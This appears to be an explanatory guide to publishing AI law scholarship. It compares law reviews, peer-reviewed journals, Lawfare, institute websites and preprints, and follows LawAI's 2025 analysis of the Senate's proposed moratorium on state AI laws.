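# Where to publish AI law scholarship: law reviews, peer-reviewed journals and Lawfare

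## Why the choice of venue matters in AI law

AI law scholarship covers questions such as who pays when an AI agent causes harm, whether a US state may regulate a model that a company sells nationwide, and what the European Union's AI Act requires of firms that build general-purpose models. Law professors, practising lawyers and researchers at independent institutes all write it. They can publish much the same analysis in different places, and the choice affects how soon it appears, who is likely to read it and how far it helps the author's career. Delay is a particular problem in this field because legislators are writing the rules now, and the journals with the most weight in American law schools can take a year to print an article.

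### The kinds of venue

In most academic disciplines, other scholars assess a manuscript before a journal accepts it, but the main journals in American law are law reviews, which law students run. According to *Goodbye to Law Reviews?*, a piece in the law school newspaper Virginia Law Weekly, students choose the articles, check that each source supports its claim, correct the citations and edit the text, some lightly and some heavily. A law school usually has a general law review, called its flagship, and often specialty journals in single fields such as technology law. Fagan (2025), in *The Coming Law Review Shortage*, puts the total on Scholastica, the online platform through which most American law reviews receive submissions, at roughly 200 flagships and 300 specialty journals. Their readers are mainly legal academics, with some judges and lawyers. Scholars call acceptance by a particular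 journal a "placement", and a good one counts for more in American legal academia than any other kind of publication.

Experts read many of these articles before publication, though not at the journal's request. Authors circulate drafts and present them at workshops, then thank their critics in the first footnote. *Acknowledgements as a Window into Legal Academia* (2020) studied this informal peer review using those footnotes from about 30,000 articles published between 2008 and 2017.

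Most law journals outside the United States are peer-reviewed, as Virginia Law Weekly points out, meaning that their editors send submissions to other scholars before accepting them. Peer-reviewed law journals publish a good deal of interdisciplinary work, and some focus on AI law, such as Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance, which sought papers on AI in the courts with *Towards Trustworthy and Responsible AI in Adjudication* (2025). In the United States, these journals usually bring less prestige. In *Purpose Over Prestige*, Pickett (2024) found only two faculty-run journals among the top 100 in a 2022 ranking by impact, the higher in 65th place. Pickett was a law review editor defending student control, but the ranking comes from Washington and Lee School of Law.

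Lawfare is an online publication on law, national security and technology. Its editors, several of them law professors, select the pieces, and its readers include officials and practising lawyers as well as scholars. An article there can make an author known in Washington, but law professors don't count it as a placement.

An institute can publish on its own website without an outside editor's consent. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent legal research organisation, decides what to post and sorts its output into research articles, reports, blog posts and commentaries. Its commentaries are short legal analyses of a current event, bill or order, published without academic review. How seriously its intended readers take such a piece depends on the institute's reputation among them.

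A preprint is a draft that the author makes public before journal publication. Legal scholars usually post theirs on the repository SSRN. A preprint doesn't carry a journal's endorsement, so readers have to judge it by its authors and its argument. It earns little credit by itself, but it lets colleagues read and cite the work while a journal is still considering it. Authors who also want technical readers can post on arXiv, the repository where computer scientists post their work. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by a large group of lawyers and computer scientists that includes LawAI's research director, Cullen O'Keefe, appeared there.

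### Placement and academic careers

Madison observed in *The Idea of the Law Review* that law professors often refer to a placement by the school's name alone, so that an author is "publishing in NYU". The name matters because it gives hiring and tenure committees a quick estimate of quality. Committee members can't read everything a candidate's field produces, and many of them work in other fields.

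Authors compete mostly over which journal takes their article. Fagan estimates that they submit about 5,000 articles a year for about 5,600 places, so a competent article will probably appear somewhere. Top journals are much harder to get into. The George Washington Law Review told him that it had received more than 2,500 submissions for eight slots. Fagan expects large language models to push submissions towards 8,000 a year, which would make a place in a mid-ranked or specialty journal harder to get and might make it more impressive to committees. He calls these numbers rough, and Scholastica declined to give him its data.

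Aspiring law professors face pressure to publish early in their careers. In *What Are Law Reviews Good For?*, a post on the bankruptcy-law blog Credit Slips, law professor and former law review editor Bob Lawless writes that they used to build up a body of published work during a law school fellowship, but now need a publication record to get one. Lawless also thinks the incentive changes what people write. He had just read a young scholar's article that had excellent results from one locality, but recommended national reforms and ignored other explanations for its findings. He didn't blame the author. He wrote that a more careful version would have been published only in a "mere" peer-reviewed journal, when the profession expected a fancy law review.

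The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Law Review Submissions Be Improved?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that a better placement is on average a useful sign of an article's quality, compared with going by authors' names or catchy abstracts. But student editors go by authors' names too, or at least by their employers. Topaz's *Inefficiency and inequity of the law review submission system* simulated a market in which overworked editors use an author's institution as a stand-in for merit. The correlation between the rank of an article's quality and the rank of its journal was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.79 under a centralised matching system of the kind that assigns doctors to hospitals. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but 0.45 is compatible with both views. Placement carries some information about an article, and a committee that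 relies on it will also be rewarding people for where they already work.

Professors of AI law follow the same norms as their colleagues. The Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence, an annual workshop, has chosen a best paper each year since 2022. All five winners went to law reviews, including Vanderbilt's, California's and Arizona's, according to Sag's list in *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 winner is due in print in 2027.

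A full-time researcher at an institute has no tenure committee to satisfy. If the intended reader is a Senate staffer or a regulator, the analysis mainly needs to be correct and arrive before the decision. A prestigious journal may still lend it authority, and a researcher who hopes to move to a law school later has reason to care where the work is published.

### Who reads law reviews

Most of the evidence on readers outside the academy concerns judges, and many judges have been dismissive of law reviews. *The Law Review Is Dead; Long Live the Law Review* (Pierce and Reuben, 2010) opens with a quote from Dennis Jacobs, chief judge of a federal appeals court: "I haven't opened up a law review in years". Chief Justice John Roberts joked in 2011 that the first article in any issue was likely to be about Kant's influence on evidence in 18th-century Bulgaria.

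Citation counts give a more mixed picture. Detweiler (2020), in *May It Please the Court*, measured the share of reported federal and state court opinions from 1945 to 2018 that cited at least one academic legal periodical. Pickett cites this study for a 70% fall since the mid-1970s. Kristina Niedringhaus gives the yearly figures in a review for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The share rose from 1.8% in 1945 to a peak of 4.9% in the mid-1970s. Since the mid-1990s it has moved between 1.5% and nearly 2%, and in 2018 it was 1.8%. Measured from the peak, that is a drop of about 63% to 2018, or 69% to the lowest recent years. The 70% figure is therefore roughly right, but the decline was over by the mid-1990s and returned the rate to its 1945 level.

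Detweiler offers several causes. Legal databases arrived in the 1970s and let judges and clerks find precedents without relying on articles. Scholars at the higher-ranked schools turned from legal doctrine towards interdisciplinary work that was less useful for deciding cases. Part of the drop in the early 1980s occurred because courts reported more opinions and the number citing articles did not keep pace. Prestige has also come to matter less to judges. Among opinions that cite law journals, the share citing the Harvard Law Review or the Yale Law Journal fell from about 34% in 1970 to about 14% in 2018.

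The US Supreme Court, by contrast, now cites law reviews more often. Newton, in *An unexpected shift to the right*, expected a decline but found that the average number of law review articles cited per opinion rose from 0.52 in 2001–2011 to 1.0 in 2013–2024. The share of opinions citing at least one rose from 20.2% to 34.0%. Conservative justices supplied 72.5% of the citations in the later period, and Newton suggests, without testing this, that they use scholarship to support overruling precedent. This is some reason to keep writing long doctrinal articles on AI law, because disputes over free speech or federal and state power may well reach the Court, where a law review article can still be useful years after publication.

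These are counts of judges' citations, which are only a proxy for reading. They don't directly measure what legislative staff or agency officials read, and those are the readers an author most needs while a bill can still be amended.

### LawAI's three teams

LawAI shows how far these audiences can differ within one organisation. Its founders met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and started it as the Legal Priorities Project, to find the most valuable subjects in legal research. They considered pandemic preparedness among other topics before settling on AI, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. LawAI tells its staff on the same page to talk often with decision-makers and find out which questions are holding them up, and says that being "erudite" is not the goal. Its *Annual Report 2025* records that it grew from 20 to 28 staff that year, with more than 30 publications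 and expenses of $5.1 million, funded by donors.

The US Law and Policy team works on current questions of American policy and produced seven of the year's publications. In June 2025, when the Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, the team briefed congressional staff and posted its legal analysis on LawAI's site. A law review could hardly have published that analysis before the vote. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow, made the longer-range argument in Lawfare about how Congress should go about overriding state AI laws. The institute also seeks this policy audience in person. In August 2026, it co-hosted a discussion of AI agents escaping containment, with a member of Congress as keynote speaker (LawAI, 2026).

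The EU Law team interprets the AI Act, which has 113 articles and 13 annexes. Officials, companies and courts will be arguing over its wording for years. The team is publishing the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* with the University of Cambridge. Unlike the short commentaries on LawAI's site, it is a reference work on the Act's provisions, which suits readers who need to look up a provision more than they need a thesis. In-house editors and a dozen outside contributors are writing it, and it has been coming out chapter by chapter since early 2026.

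Legal Frontiers, the third team, develops ideas for problems that LawAI expects more capable AI to cause. It uses traditional academic venues most. Its article proposing "law-following AI", or AI agents that refuse to act illegally, went to the Fordham Law Review; a book by Matthijs Maas on global AI governance went to Oxford University Press; and an article on degrees of openness in AI systems went to the Wisconsin Law Review. This choice fits the team's expectation, stated in the annual report, that most of its effect will come from other scholars, analysts and practitioners who take up its ideas. Many of those scholars are professors who read and cite law reviews.

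Career concerns probably affect the choice of venue too. LawAI's visiting fellows and affiliates include several American law professors, two of whom, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma, co-wrote the Wisconsin article with a third author. These professors have the usual academic reasons to want a good placement, whatever the institute's priorities.

### Prestige as a way to build a field

Some scholars have wanted a prestigious venue more to benefit the subject than their own careers. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco to discuss what law could do about large-scale harm from AI. Three law professors, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier, then proposed a symposium on AI safety at a top law review, with a call for papers, an in-person event and publication of the selected articles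 together. They sought money for flights and hotels through Manifund, a charitable funding platform.

The argument for the grant was that young academics are wary of a subject their seniors regard as fringe, and that an issue of a leading law review on AI safety would show them that the profession took it seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who recommended the grant, wrote that a symposium would greatly increase AI safety's prestige within legal academia and that there was enough interest to make it the right time to ask. The proposal's stated risk was that perhaps no top law review would be interested, in which case the organisers might spend the money on something like a prize competition.

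It stalled earlier, when Manifund told Salib that it could not pay because a rush of year-end grants had used up its money. The group's next public step was *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda published in Lawfare in March 2024. The agenda set out questions for fields from tax to criminal procedure and announced a new Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could workshop their papers. Salib now co-directs the center, according to AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib*.

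No leading flagship appears to have held the AI safety symposium they had in mind. Specialty journals have come closest. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal held a symposium on AI governance in February 2025, and the *Foreword* (2026) to the resulting issue appeared about a year later. In 2026 the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology co-sponsored a meeting of twenty experts on AI agents. Yockey, one of its organisers, argues in *Symposium Rules* that such events will matter more as AI makes polished prose easy to produce, because authors have to defend their arguments in person. Meanwhile, the flagships published AI safety work as individual articles. Salib himself, with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, placed *AI Rights for Human Safety* in the Virginia Law Review. The field reached top journals without a symposium, though one might have brought in more people sooner.

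Lawless writes that too many law review articles are disengaged from the conversations that judges, practitioners and policymakers are having. If he is right, publishing in law reviews wins a field prestige mainly among professors. That was a reasonable aim for Arbel and his co-organisers, who were trying to recruit professors, but it would be a poor plan for someone trying to fix a definition in a pending bill. Lawfare has since run a symposium of its own, on AI liability, at Georgetown's law school and posted the articles online. In a Volokh Conspiracy post, *Lawfare AI Liability Symposium*, one contributor described his piece as a "shortish digest" of longer articles he had already published.

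## Submitting to student-edited law reviews and peer-reviewed journals

Law professors usually submit a finished article to dozens of law reviews at once, but peer-reviewed journals normally require them to submit to only one journal at a time. This difference affects how long publication takes and how much choice they have over where the article is published.

### From submission to print at a law review

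Law reviews fill their volumes in two seasons. In 2025, most began opening in late January and late July, with peaks on 1 February and 1 August, according to Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026). Just over half of the year's submissions arrived in the six weeks after those two dates. About 46% of law reviews leave their accounts open all year, but their editors may not be reviewing submissions all year, and Scholastica regularly reminds boards to close their accounts when they aren't. The median article had 21,656 words.

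Acceptances took 19 days on average, and authors received about 80% of offers within 25 days of submitting, though a few came as late as 150 days. Rejections took 47 days on average, up from 29 the year before. Scholastica thinks many boards hold on to submissions until they have filled their last slot, then reject the rest on the same day. An author can therefore infer very little from a long silence.

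Law reviews accepted about one in 14 of the submissions they decided on. This ratio doesn't measure an article's chance of publication, because each article goes to many journals. At that rate, an author who submitted to 42 law reviews would get three offers on average and could accept only one, though in practice some articles get several offers and others get none. Authors also withdraw from the remaining journals once they accept an offer, so many submissions never receive a decision.

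An author with an offer can accept it or ask higher-ranked journals to expedite their review, and can do the same with any offer that follows. Vanderbilt Law Review tries to finish its review before the first journal's deadline but does not promise to, according to its *Submissions* page. According to NYU Law Review's *Article Submissions Guidelines*, an expedite request made less than a week before the deadline may put the article at a disadvantage. NYU's offers in response to expedite requests stay open for one hour, according to its *For Authors* page on Scholastica, so an author should decide whether to accept before sending the request.

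Stanford Law Review gives authors at least seven days to decide on an offer, under a commitment it made with several other law reviews in 2011. On its *Article Submissions* page, it advises authors who would most like to publish there to send it the article exclusively for at least ten days. Its whole articles committee reads every piece it accepts, so it can rarely meet another journal's short deadline. Stanford opened for submissions on 17 July in 2026, so an author could follow this advice and still submit to the other journals by 1 August.

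The students then edit the article, and Vanderbilt prints it roughly six to twelve months after acceptance.

### What the delay does to an argument

Suppose an author finishes a draft in mid-October, when most law reviews have nearly filled their autumn slots, and waits until 1 February to submit it. At the average speed, a journal accepts it around 20 February. At Vanderbilt's stated pace, it then appears between late August and the following February, 10 to 16 months after the author finished it. Vanderbilt itself has no issues between May and October, so the likely range there is 12 to 15 months. Finishing in late July would have avoided more than three months of waiting.

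AI systems change a good deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, after 12 to 15 months, the models on sale at publication could manage tasks ten to eighteen times as long as the models the author knew about could. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The tasks mostly involve software, so the trend is only a rough guide to how fast AI improves at anything else.

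Arguments that depend on what AI can't do are the most likely to be out of date by publication. If an article proposes a lenient liability rule because a person has to check an AI agent's every step, that may no longer be true by the time the article appears. An argument about the wording of a pending bill can go out of date even faster. But whether a US state may regulate a model sold nationwide depends on the Constitution and on precedents about interstate commerce, which better models don't change. The case for some proposals, such as AI agents that refuse to act illegally, gets stronger as agents become able to do more.

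Authors can also write with AI progress in mind. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) argues that AI will bring the cost of complying with regulation close to zero. He relies on what he calls modest predictions about near-term AI, so further progress strengthens his argument. He also argues that if AI turns out to be too unreliable for routine compliance work, that is itself a reason to regulate it. An article built on a conditional claim, such as "if agents can do this unsupervised, the law should do that," will stay relevant longer than one that reports what agents could do when it was written. Posting a preprint gets the argument to readers sooner but doesn't speed up placement.

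### Peer-reviewed journals

*For authors* (2026) describes peer review at Internet Policy Review, a European journal on internet regulation. The editorial team first checks that a submission suits the journal. An academic editor then recruits two referees, who agree to report within four weeks, and a third if the first two contradict each other. The editors then accept the article, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. They read the revised version again before publishing. The process typically takes about six months. Articles should be around 6,000 words, less than a third of the length of the median law review article, so a law review draft would have to be rewritten before submission.

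A journal's average time to first decision may not show how long peer review takes. The International Review of Law, Computers & Technology averaged 13 days from submission to first decision in figures from 2023–24, according to Informa Healthcare's *About this journal*. That average probably includes many quick rejections, because an editor screens submissions before any referee sees them. The journal accepted 14% of submissions and put accepted articles online within 20 days.

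At HKS Misinformation Review, a Harvard journal outside law, the time to a first decision in 2024 was 9 days, according to *About our Numbers*. The first decision after peer review took 42 days, acceptance took 124, and publication took another 32, so a successful article appeared about five months after submission.

These figures also leave out time lost to earlier rejections by other journals. Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, complains in TeachPrivacy's *Law Reviews* that authors have to try peer-reviewed journals one at a time and start again after each rejection. Three rejections at 42 days each would delay submission to a fourth journal by about four months. Solove concludes that student-edited journals are faster, which is probably true for an article that needs several attempts.

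The Journal of Free Speech Law requires exclusive submission but answers within 14 days, or up to 21 around holidays, according to "Journal of Free Speech Law" on The Volokh Conspiracy. Its most recent articles at the time came out three to five months after submission, including time for revisions, and the fastest took two and a half. The journal has no fixed number of slots, so articles don't wait for an issue to fill. A draft submitted in mid-October could appear between mid-January and mid-March, perhaps before a law review would have accepted it. Authors get anonymous referee comments whether or not the journal accepts the article.

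The journal covers a limited range of subjects, so an article on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech would fit, but one on who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes would not. It has published just over 100 articles in under five years, and its editors count citations to them in 13 court cases and more than 400 other articles.

### Options between the two

Some specialty journals follow the flagships' calendar. The Harvard Journal of Law and Technology reviews submissions from 1 February and 1 August until each issue is full, and usually takes two to four weeks, according to its *Submitting to JOLT* (2026). Others accept submissions all year, which is more useful to someone with a draft in October. Harvard National Security Journal does so, according to its *Submissions* (2025) page, and aims to decide within six weeks, though exams can cause delays. Stanford Journal of AI/Web3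 Law & Policy does too, according to its *For Authors* page, and publishes articles online a season before print. Stanford Law & Policy Review's *For Authors* page lists January as the usual start of its winter review, a few weeks before the main opening.

Northwestern University Law Review, a flagship journal, offered an early round of exclusive review in the winter of 2025–26. According to its *For Authors* page, articles submitted between 1 December and 5 January would get decisions by the end of January. Authors had to accept any offer, so they could not use it to request expedited review elsewhere. An author who would be happy with Northwestern risked little, because a rejection would arrive just before most other law reviews opened for submissions.

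Special issues can be faster still, since the editors choose the theme and often the contributors in advance. The Network Law Review, an online publication, held a workshop in Hong Kong in May 2025 for the contributors to its issue on the law and economics of AI. Ohm's essay for that issue came out on 2 September, a little over three months later, helped by its short length of 13 pages. The peer-reviewed Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance also publishes themed issues, such as one on AI liability with a deadline of 28 February 2026. This route suits authors whose topic matches an open call.

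Several flagship law reviews also publish shorter work online. NYU Law Review's online edition takes features of 10,000 to 20,000 words and topical pieces of up to 5,000, and aims to publish them faster than print articles. Vanderbilt's online companion considers essays year-round. A hiring committee may give an online piece less credit than a print article, but the author gets student editing and a well-known journal's name with a shorter wait.

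### Should students choose the articles?

In 2004, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, made the best-known modern attack on student editing. *Posner on law review articles* quotes him as saying that too many articles are "too long, too dull, and too heavily annotated". He also thought students published interdisciplinary articles with no merit at all, which marginalised the legal scholarship they could handle well. Ideally, he wrote, law schools would "take back" their reviews and have faculty edit them. Harnad (2004), in *Re: The Special Case of Law Reviews*, pointed out that this would not be peer review, since the qualified experts may work anywhere. A school's own professors could lack expertise in an article's subject just as its students do.

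Solove defends student-edited law reviews by arguing that peers still assess articles, but after publication. Publishing costs little, so a bad article in print does little harm, and scholars who don't trust an article's placement can judge it for themselves. He also accepts the long background sections that students want, because they let people outside the field follow the argument. This is useful in AI law, where a judge may need to know how a company trains a model to understand the legal point. His claim that scholars can ignore placement is weaker, because hiring committees rely on it and often decide before peers have assessed the article.

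In *The Law Review Project*, Green concedes that choosing articles is the hardest part of a student editor's job and that students are not well suited to it. A new articles editor has typically studied law for only twenty months, may rely on the author's prestige, and can't easily tell whether a claim to originality is true. But he points out that referees have professional interests in what their field counts as good work, and that scholars in close networks can favour their friends. Student boards change every year, which gives new subjects and methods a chance that established scholars might refuse them.

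Green's point about new subjects fits AI safety well, because senior academics regarded the field as fringe only a few years ago. Posner's criticism applies more to articles with technical claims. Students can check that a cited paper supports a sentence about how models behave, but few can tell whether the paper is any good. Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance's *Review process* addresses this problem, as its editors try to get one review of every paper from a subject expert and another from someone in a different discipline. Some law reviews have partly adopted peer-review practices. Stanford Law Review hides authors' names from its voting editors until the final vote and puts submissions through a form of peer review that fits its timetable.

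### Fagan's forecast of a shortage

All of these routes depend on editors keeping up with submissions. Fagan's forecast of 8,000 submissions a year rests on assumptions about how much each group of authors will write. He assumes that, of 5,000 law professors, the most productive quarter will go from two articles a year to three, the middle half will go from one every two years to one a year, and the least productive quarter will still write nothing. That adds 2,500 articles a year. Aspiring professors, practitioners, foreign scholars and academics from other fields add about 650 more, while the number of places stays the same.

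Fagan puts the shortage at about 3,000 articles a year, but that is the increase in submissions. With 8,000 articles and 5,600 places, about 2,400 would go unpublished. He may also have undercounted the places, because his calculation uses 350 specialty journals and Scholastica lists 542. If the other 190 each published six articles a year, his figure for the smallest journals, there would be nearly 6,800 places and the shortage would be about half as large. Some of those journals may publish fewer than six, so the shortage could be between these two estimates.

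He assumed authors would need days or weeks for drafting instead of months, which now looks cautious. TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, shared a law review article that Claude Fable 5 had generated in less than an hour. Perlman's prompt asked for a groundbreaking theory that would appeal to the most selective law reviews. If a draft takes an hour, the limit on output is how many articles a professor is willing to check and sign.

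Submissions have also grown in other fields. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), submissions on one publishing platform grew by 33% in 2026, after 17% the year before, with the fastest growth at the smallest and least selective journals. Internet Policy Review announced in October 2026 that a "massive increase in submissions" since 2025 had delayed its first screening, and advised authors in a hurry to look elsewhere. Law reviews may not see the same growth, but if authors wrote 60% more articles, every journal they routinely submit to would have 60% more to read. Fagan expects overworked students to rely even more on authors' names and employers, which would favour professors at famous schools over researchers at a young institute.

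### Rules on authors' use of AI

In a November 2024 survey reported by the ABA Journal, 68% of the law reviews that answered had no AI policy, though many didn't answer. Several leading journals now have AI policies, and these differ enough to matter to an author who submits the same manuscript to all of them.

Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) requires disclosure when AI has significantly affected an article's substance, originality or reliability. This includes using AI to generate arguments, draft large sections or run an empirical analysis, but not for minor copy-editing or finding sources. Stanford may withdraw an acceptance over invented sources. Harvard JOLT allows AI at any stage but asks authors to disclose every use in a footnote, including copy-editing. Vanderbilt Law Review requires authors to produce all substantive aspects of their work independently. An author who had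 a model draft a large section could therefore submit to JOLT with a footnote, would have to tell Stanford, and would probably break Vanderbilt's rule. Internet Policy Review bars the use of generative AI to write articles.

Law reviews also differ in the AI paperwork they ask for. NYU Law Review asks for a form even from authors who used no AI. California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) requires authors to sign an agreement after the journal accepts their work. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review, in its *Generative AI Use Policy*, asks authors to identify which sections AI wrote or substantially revised.

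AI law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein think mandatory disclosure of AI use is a mistake. In "Large Language Scholarship", forthcoming in the FIU Law Review, they argue that scholars will inevitably use AI because the technology is improving quickly, the pressure to publish is relentless and detection is practically impossible. They would instead hold authors fully accountable for everything they publish, and they don't think traditional plagiarism norms apply to AI tools, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *AI-Generated Legal Scholarship* (2026). If they are right about detection, disclosure rules mostly bind people who would have been honest anyway. A study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, announced in Price's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2026), found that journals' policies had not held back AI-assisted writing.

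Detection may be less hopeless than Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used* (2026) describes how Julian Nyarko ran articles from top law reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 9 of 273 articles (3.3%) in 2025 and 25 of 165 (15.2%) in 2026. About 1% of the words in the 2026 articles appeared to be AI-written, but in one article the share was 64.6%. The philosopher and law professor who runs the blog wrote that the author of that article should lose tenure or be fired. Since law reviews print articles months after accepting them, many of the 2026 articles probably date from 2025, and the current share among new submissions could be higher.

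From 2027, Scholastica's *New Law Review AI Disclosure Feature* will let law reviews collect authors' AI disclosures through its submission form if they adopt a common set of guidelines. Each participating journal will have to state which AI uses it permits and prohibits, and authors will see those policies before they submit.

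## Publishing within hours or weeks: Lawfare, institute websites and preprints

Senators can rewrite a bill overnight, so authors who hope to influence its wording need a faster outlet than a law review, usually an edited online publication or an institute's website.

### Lawfare and Just Security

Lawfare wants articles of 1,500 to 3,000 words centred on legal or policy analysis, according to its *Editorial Guidelines*. That is roughly a tenth of the length of the median law review article. Authors link to their sources instead of using footnotes, put the argument near the top, and treat opposing views fairly. Lawfare almost never runs op-eds and discourages phrases like "Congress must act to" followed by a niche policy the author favours.

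Authors can still make recommendations. In *Congress Should Do Something*, first published by Lawfare, Bullock (2026) called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but argued that the Act would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state AI laws.

Lawfare rejects articles written mainly by generative AI. Authors may use AI for research or help with drafting without disclosing it, but if they cite AI output as a source, such as an AI analysis of a large dataset, they must label it, describe the method and explain why using AI was appropriate.

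Authors keep their copyright but give Lawfare the exclusive right to publish the piece for the first 90 days, unless Lawfare consents in writing to publication elsewhere. Afterwards, the author can republish it anywhere with credit and a link to the original. Lawfare seems willing to allow earlier republication, since it published an article by Bullock on 24 November 2025 and LawAI reposted it in December.

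The guidelines give no timeline for editors' work. Lawfare published Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, four days after the event it opens with, an attempt by congressional Republicans on 20 November to add an AI provision to a defence bill. A piece by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, appeared eight days after the House of Representatives passed the bill he was criticising. Neither case shows when the author submitted, and Bullock could have written most of his article earlier and added a new opening. Both men also had ties to LawAI and a record of work on AI policy, so a first-time contributor may wait longer.

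Just Security, a similar publication based at New York University's law school, aims to reply within five business days but can't always answer everyone. It accepts only full drafts, and authors must confirm that they haven't submitted the piece elsewhere. Most of its articles are 1,200 to 2,500 words long. Its AI rule is stricter than Lawfare's, because authors must write the text themselves and can't use AI-written passages even if they disclose them. Just Security also asks authors to disclose their involvement in any legal matter they write about, which could apply to institute staff who have advised on a bill.

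Lawfare also publishes research reports, which are much longer than its articles and suit studies that need space to set out their evidence.

### Preprints

Posting a long draft on SSRN publicly records when the author made an argument, which helps if someone else publishes the same idea while a law review is still editing the article. Colleagues can also suggest changes while there is time to make them. American law reviews generally accept articles that are already on SSRN.

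No editor or referee has checked a preprint's argument, however, and a journalist or legislative aide could mistake a neatly formatted one for a published article. Authors also revise their drafts, so anyone citing one should give its date. ArXiv makes this easier by keeping every version available.

A preprint's length limits its usefulness during a legislative debate, because an aide with two days before a vote is unlikely to read 20,000 words. Preprints work better for arguments that will still matter in several months. Lawfare expects to be the first to publish the pieces it accepts, so an author planning to offer it a short piece should ask before posting the same text on SSRN.

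### LawAI's commentaries on the moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule limits such bills to budgetary matters, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether each provision complies.

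Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million for AI would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The money would go through BEAD, an existing $42.45 billion broadband programme. The parliamentarian cleared this version on Saturday 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

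By 26 June, LawAI had posted an analysis of the new text. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued that a state that accepted any of the new $500 million could lose its share of the original $42.45 billion, although Cruz said that only the new money was at stake. One subsection applied the condition only to new money, but another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, with no limit on which funds. Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably sue to enforce the moratorium, because the bill said that participating states could not enforce AI laws and did not make loss of funding the only penalty. Courts had allowed private lawsuits under similar wording in an airline law.

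On 26 June the same two lawyers wrote a memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), that they did not intend to publish. In it they turned both points into objections under the Senate's rules. Since the moratorium was not itself a spending measure, it had to be a necessary term or condition of federal spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be a condition of a grant, but they argued that a company's right to sue could not, because the company was not a party to the grant. They suggested limiting the condition to the new money and making the loss of that money the only penalty. LawAI published the memo on 30 June, noting that both problems remained in the bill as of 2:50 pm that day.

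Meanwhile, Cruz had negotiated an amendment with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who opposed the moratorium. The amendment cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed exemptions for state laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices. Arnold and Bullock posted their analysis, *The AI Moratorium* (2025), at 9:55 pm on 29 June and updated it at 10:28 pm, the day before the senators announced their deal.

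Arnold and Bullock mainly argued that the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. An exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation, might fail that test because it affects AI companies almost exclusively. The burden clause came at the end of the list of exemptions, after a comma suggesting that it applied to every item and not just the last one, common law. They accepted that other readings were possible but expected companies to go to court over the question.

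Other groups reached similar conclusions on 30 June. In *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen called the exemptions meaningless because of the burden clause. The privacy group EPIC (2025) also thought states might be unable to enforce the laws listed. But a supporter of the moratorium disagreed in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He thought the amendment only spelled out protections already in the bill, and predicted that states would stretch the exemptions to regulate AI under other names. An aide who read only LawAI's analysis would not have known how strongly supporters disputed it.

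### Who used the commentaries, and how the vote went

The clearest evidence that LawAI's broadband analysis was used comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 26 June, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) quoted it twice in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, an opinion piece for the Daily Signal. They argued that the moratorium would put rural states' broadband money at risk, while California and New York could afford to give theirs up and keep regulating. Within days, conservatives were using analysis from LawAI, which is not affiliated with any party, to argue against a Republican proposal.

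LawAI also writes in its annual report that its memos circulated widely and that it became the "go-to advisor" on subjects from broadband funding to parliamentary procedure. This is the institute's own account, in a report that thanks its donors. The office of Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar argument about broadband money in a document on the committee's website, using Utah's $317 million as an example. Her staff may have developed that argument without LawAI's help.

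On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis opposed. Blackburn had abandoned her compromise amendment with Cruz and co-sponsored the one removing the whole provision. According to the Center for American Progress, she said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her objection overlaps with LawAI's criticism of the compromise amendment, but many others were making the same point. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes groups seizing on the loophole in the compromise.

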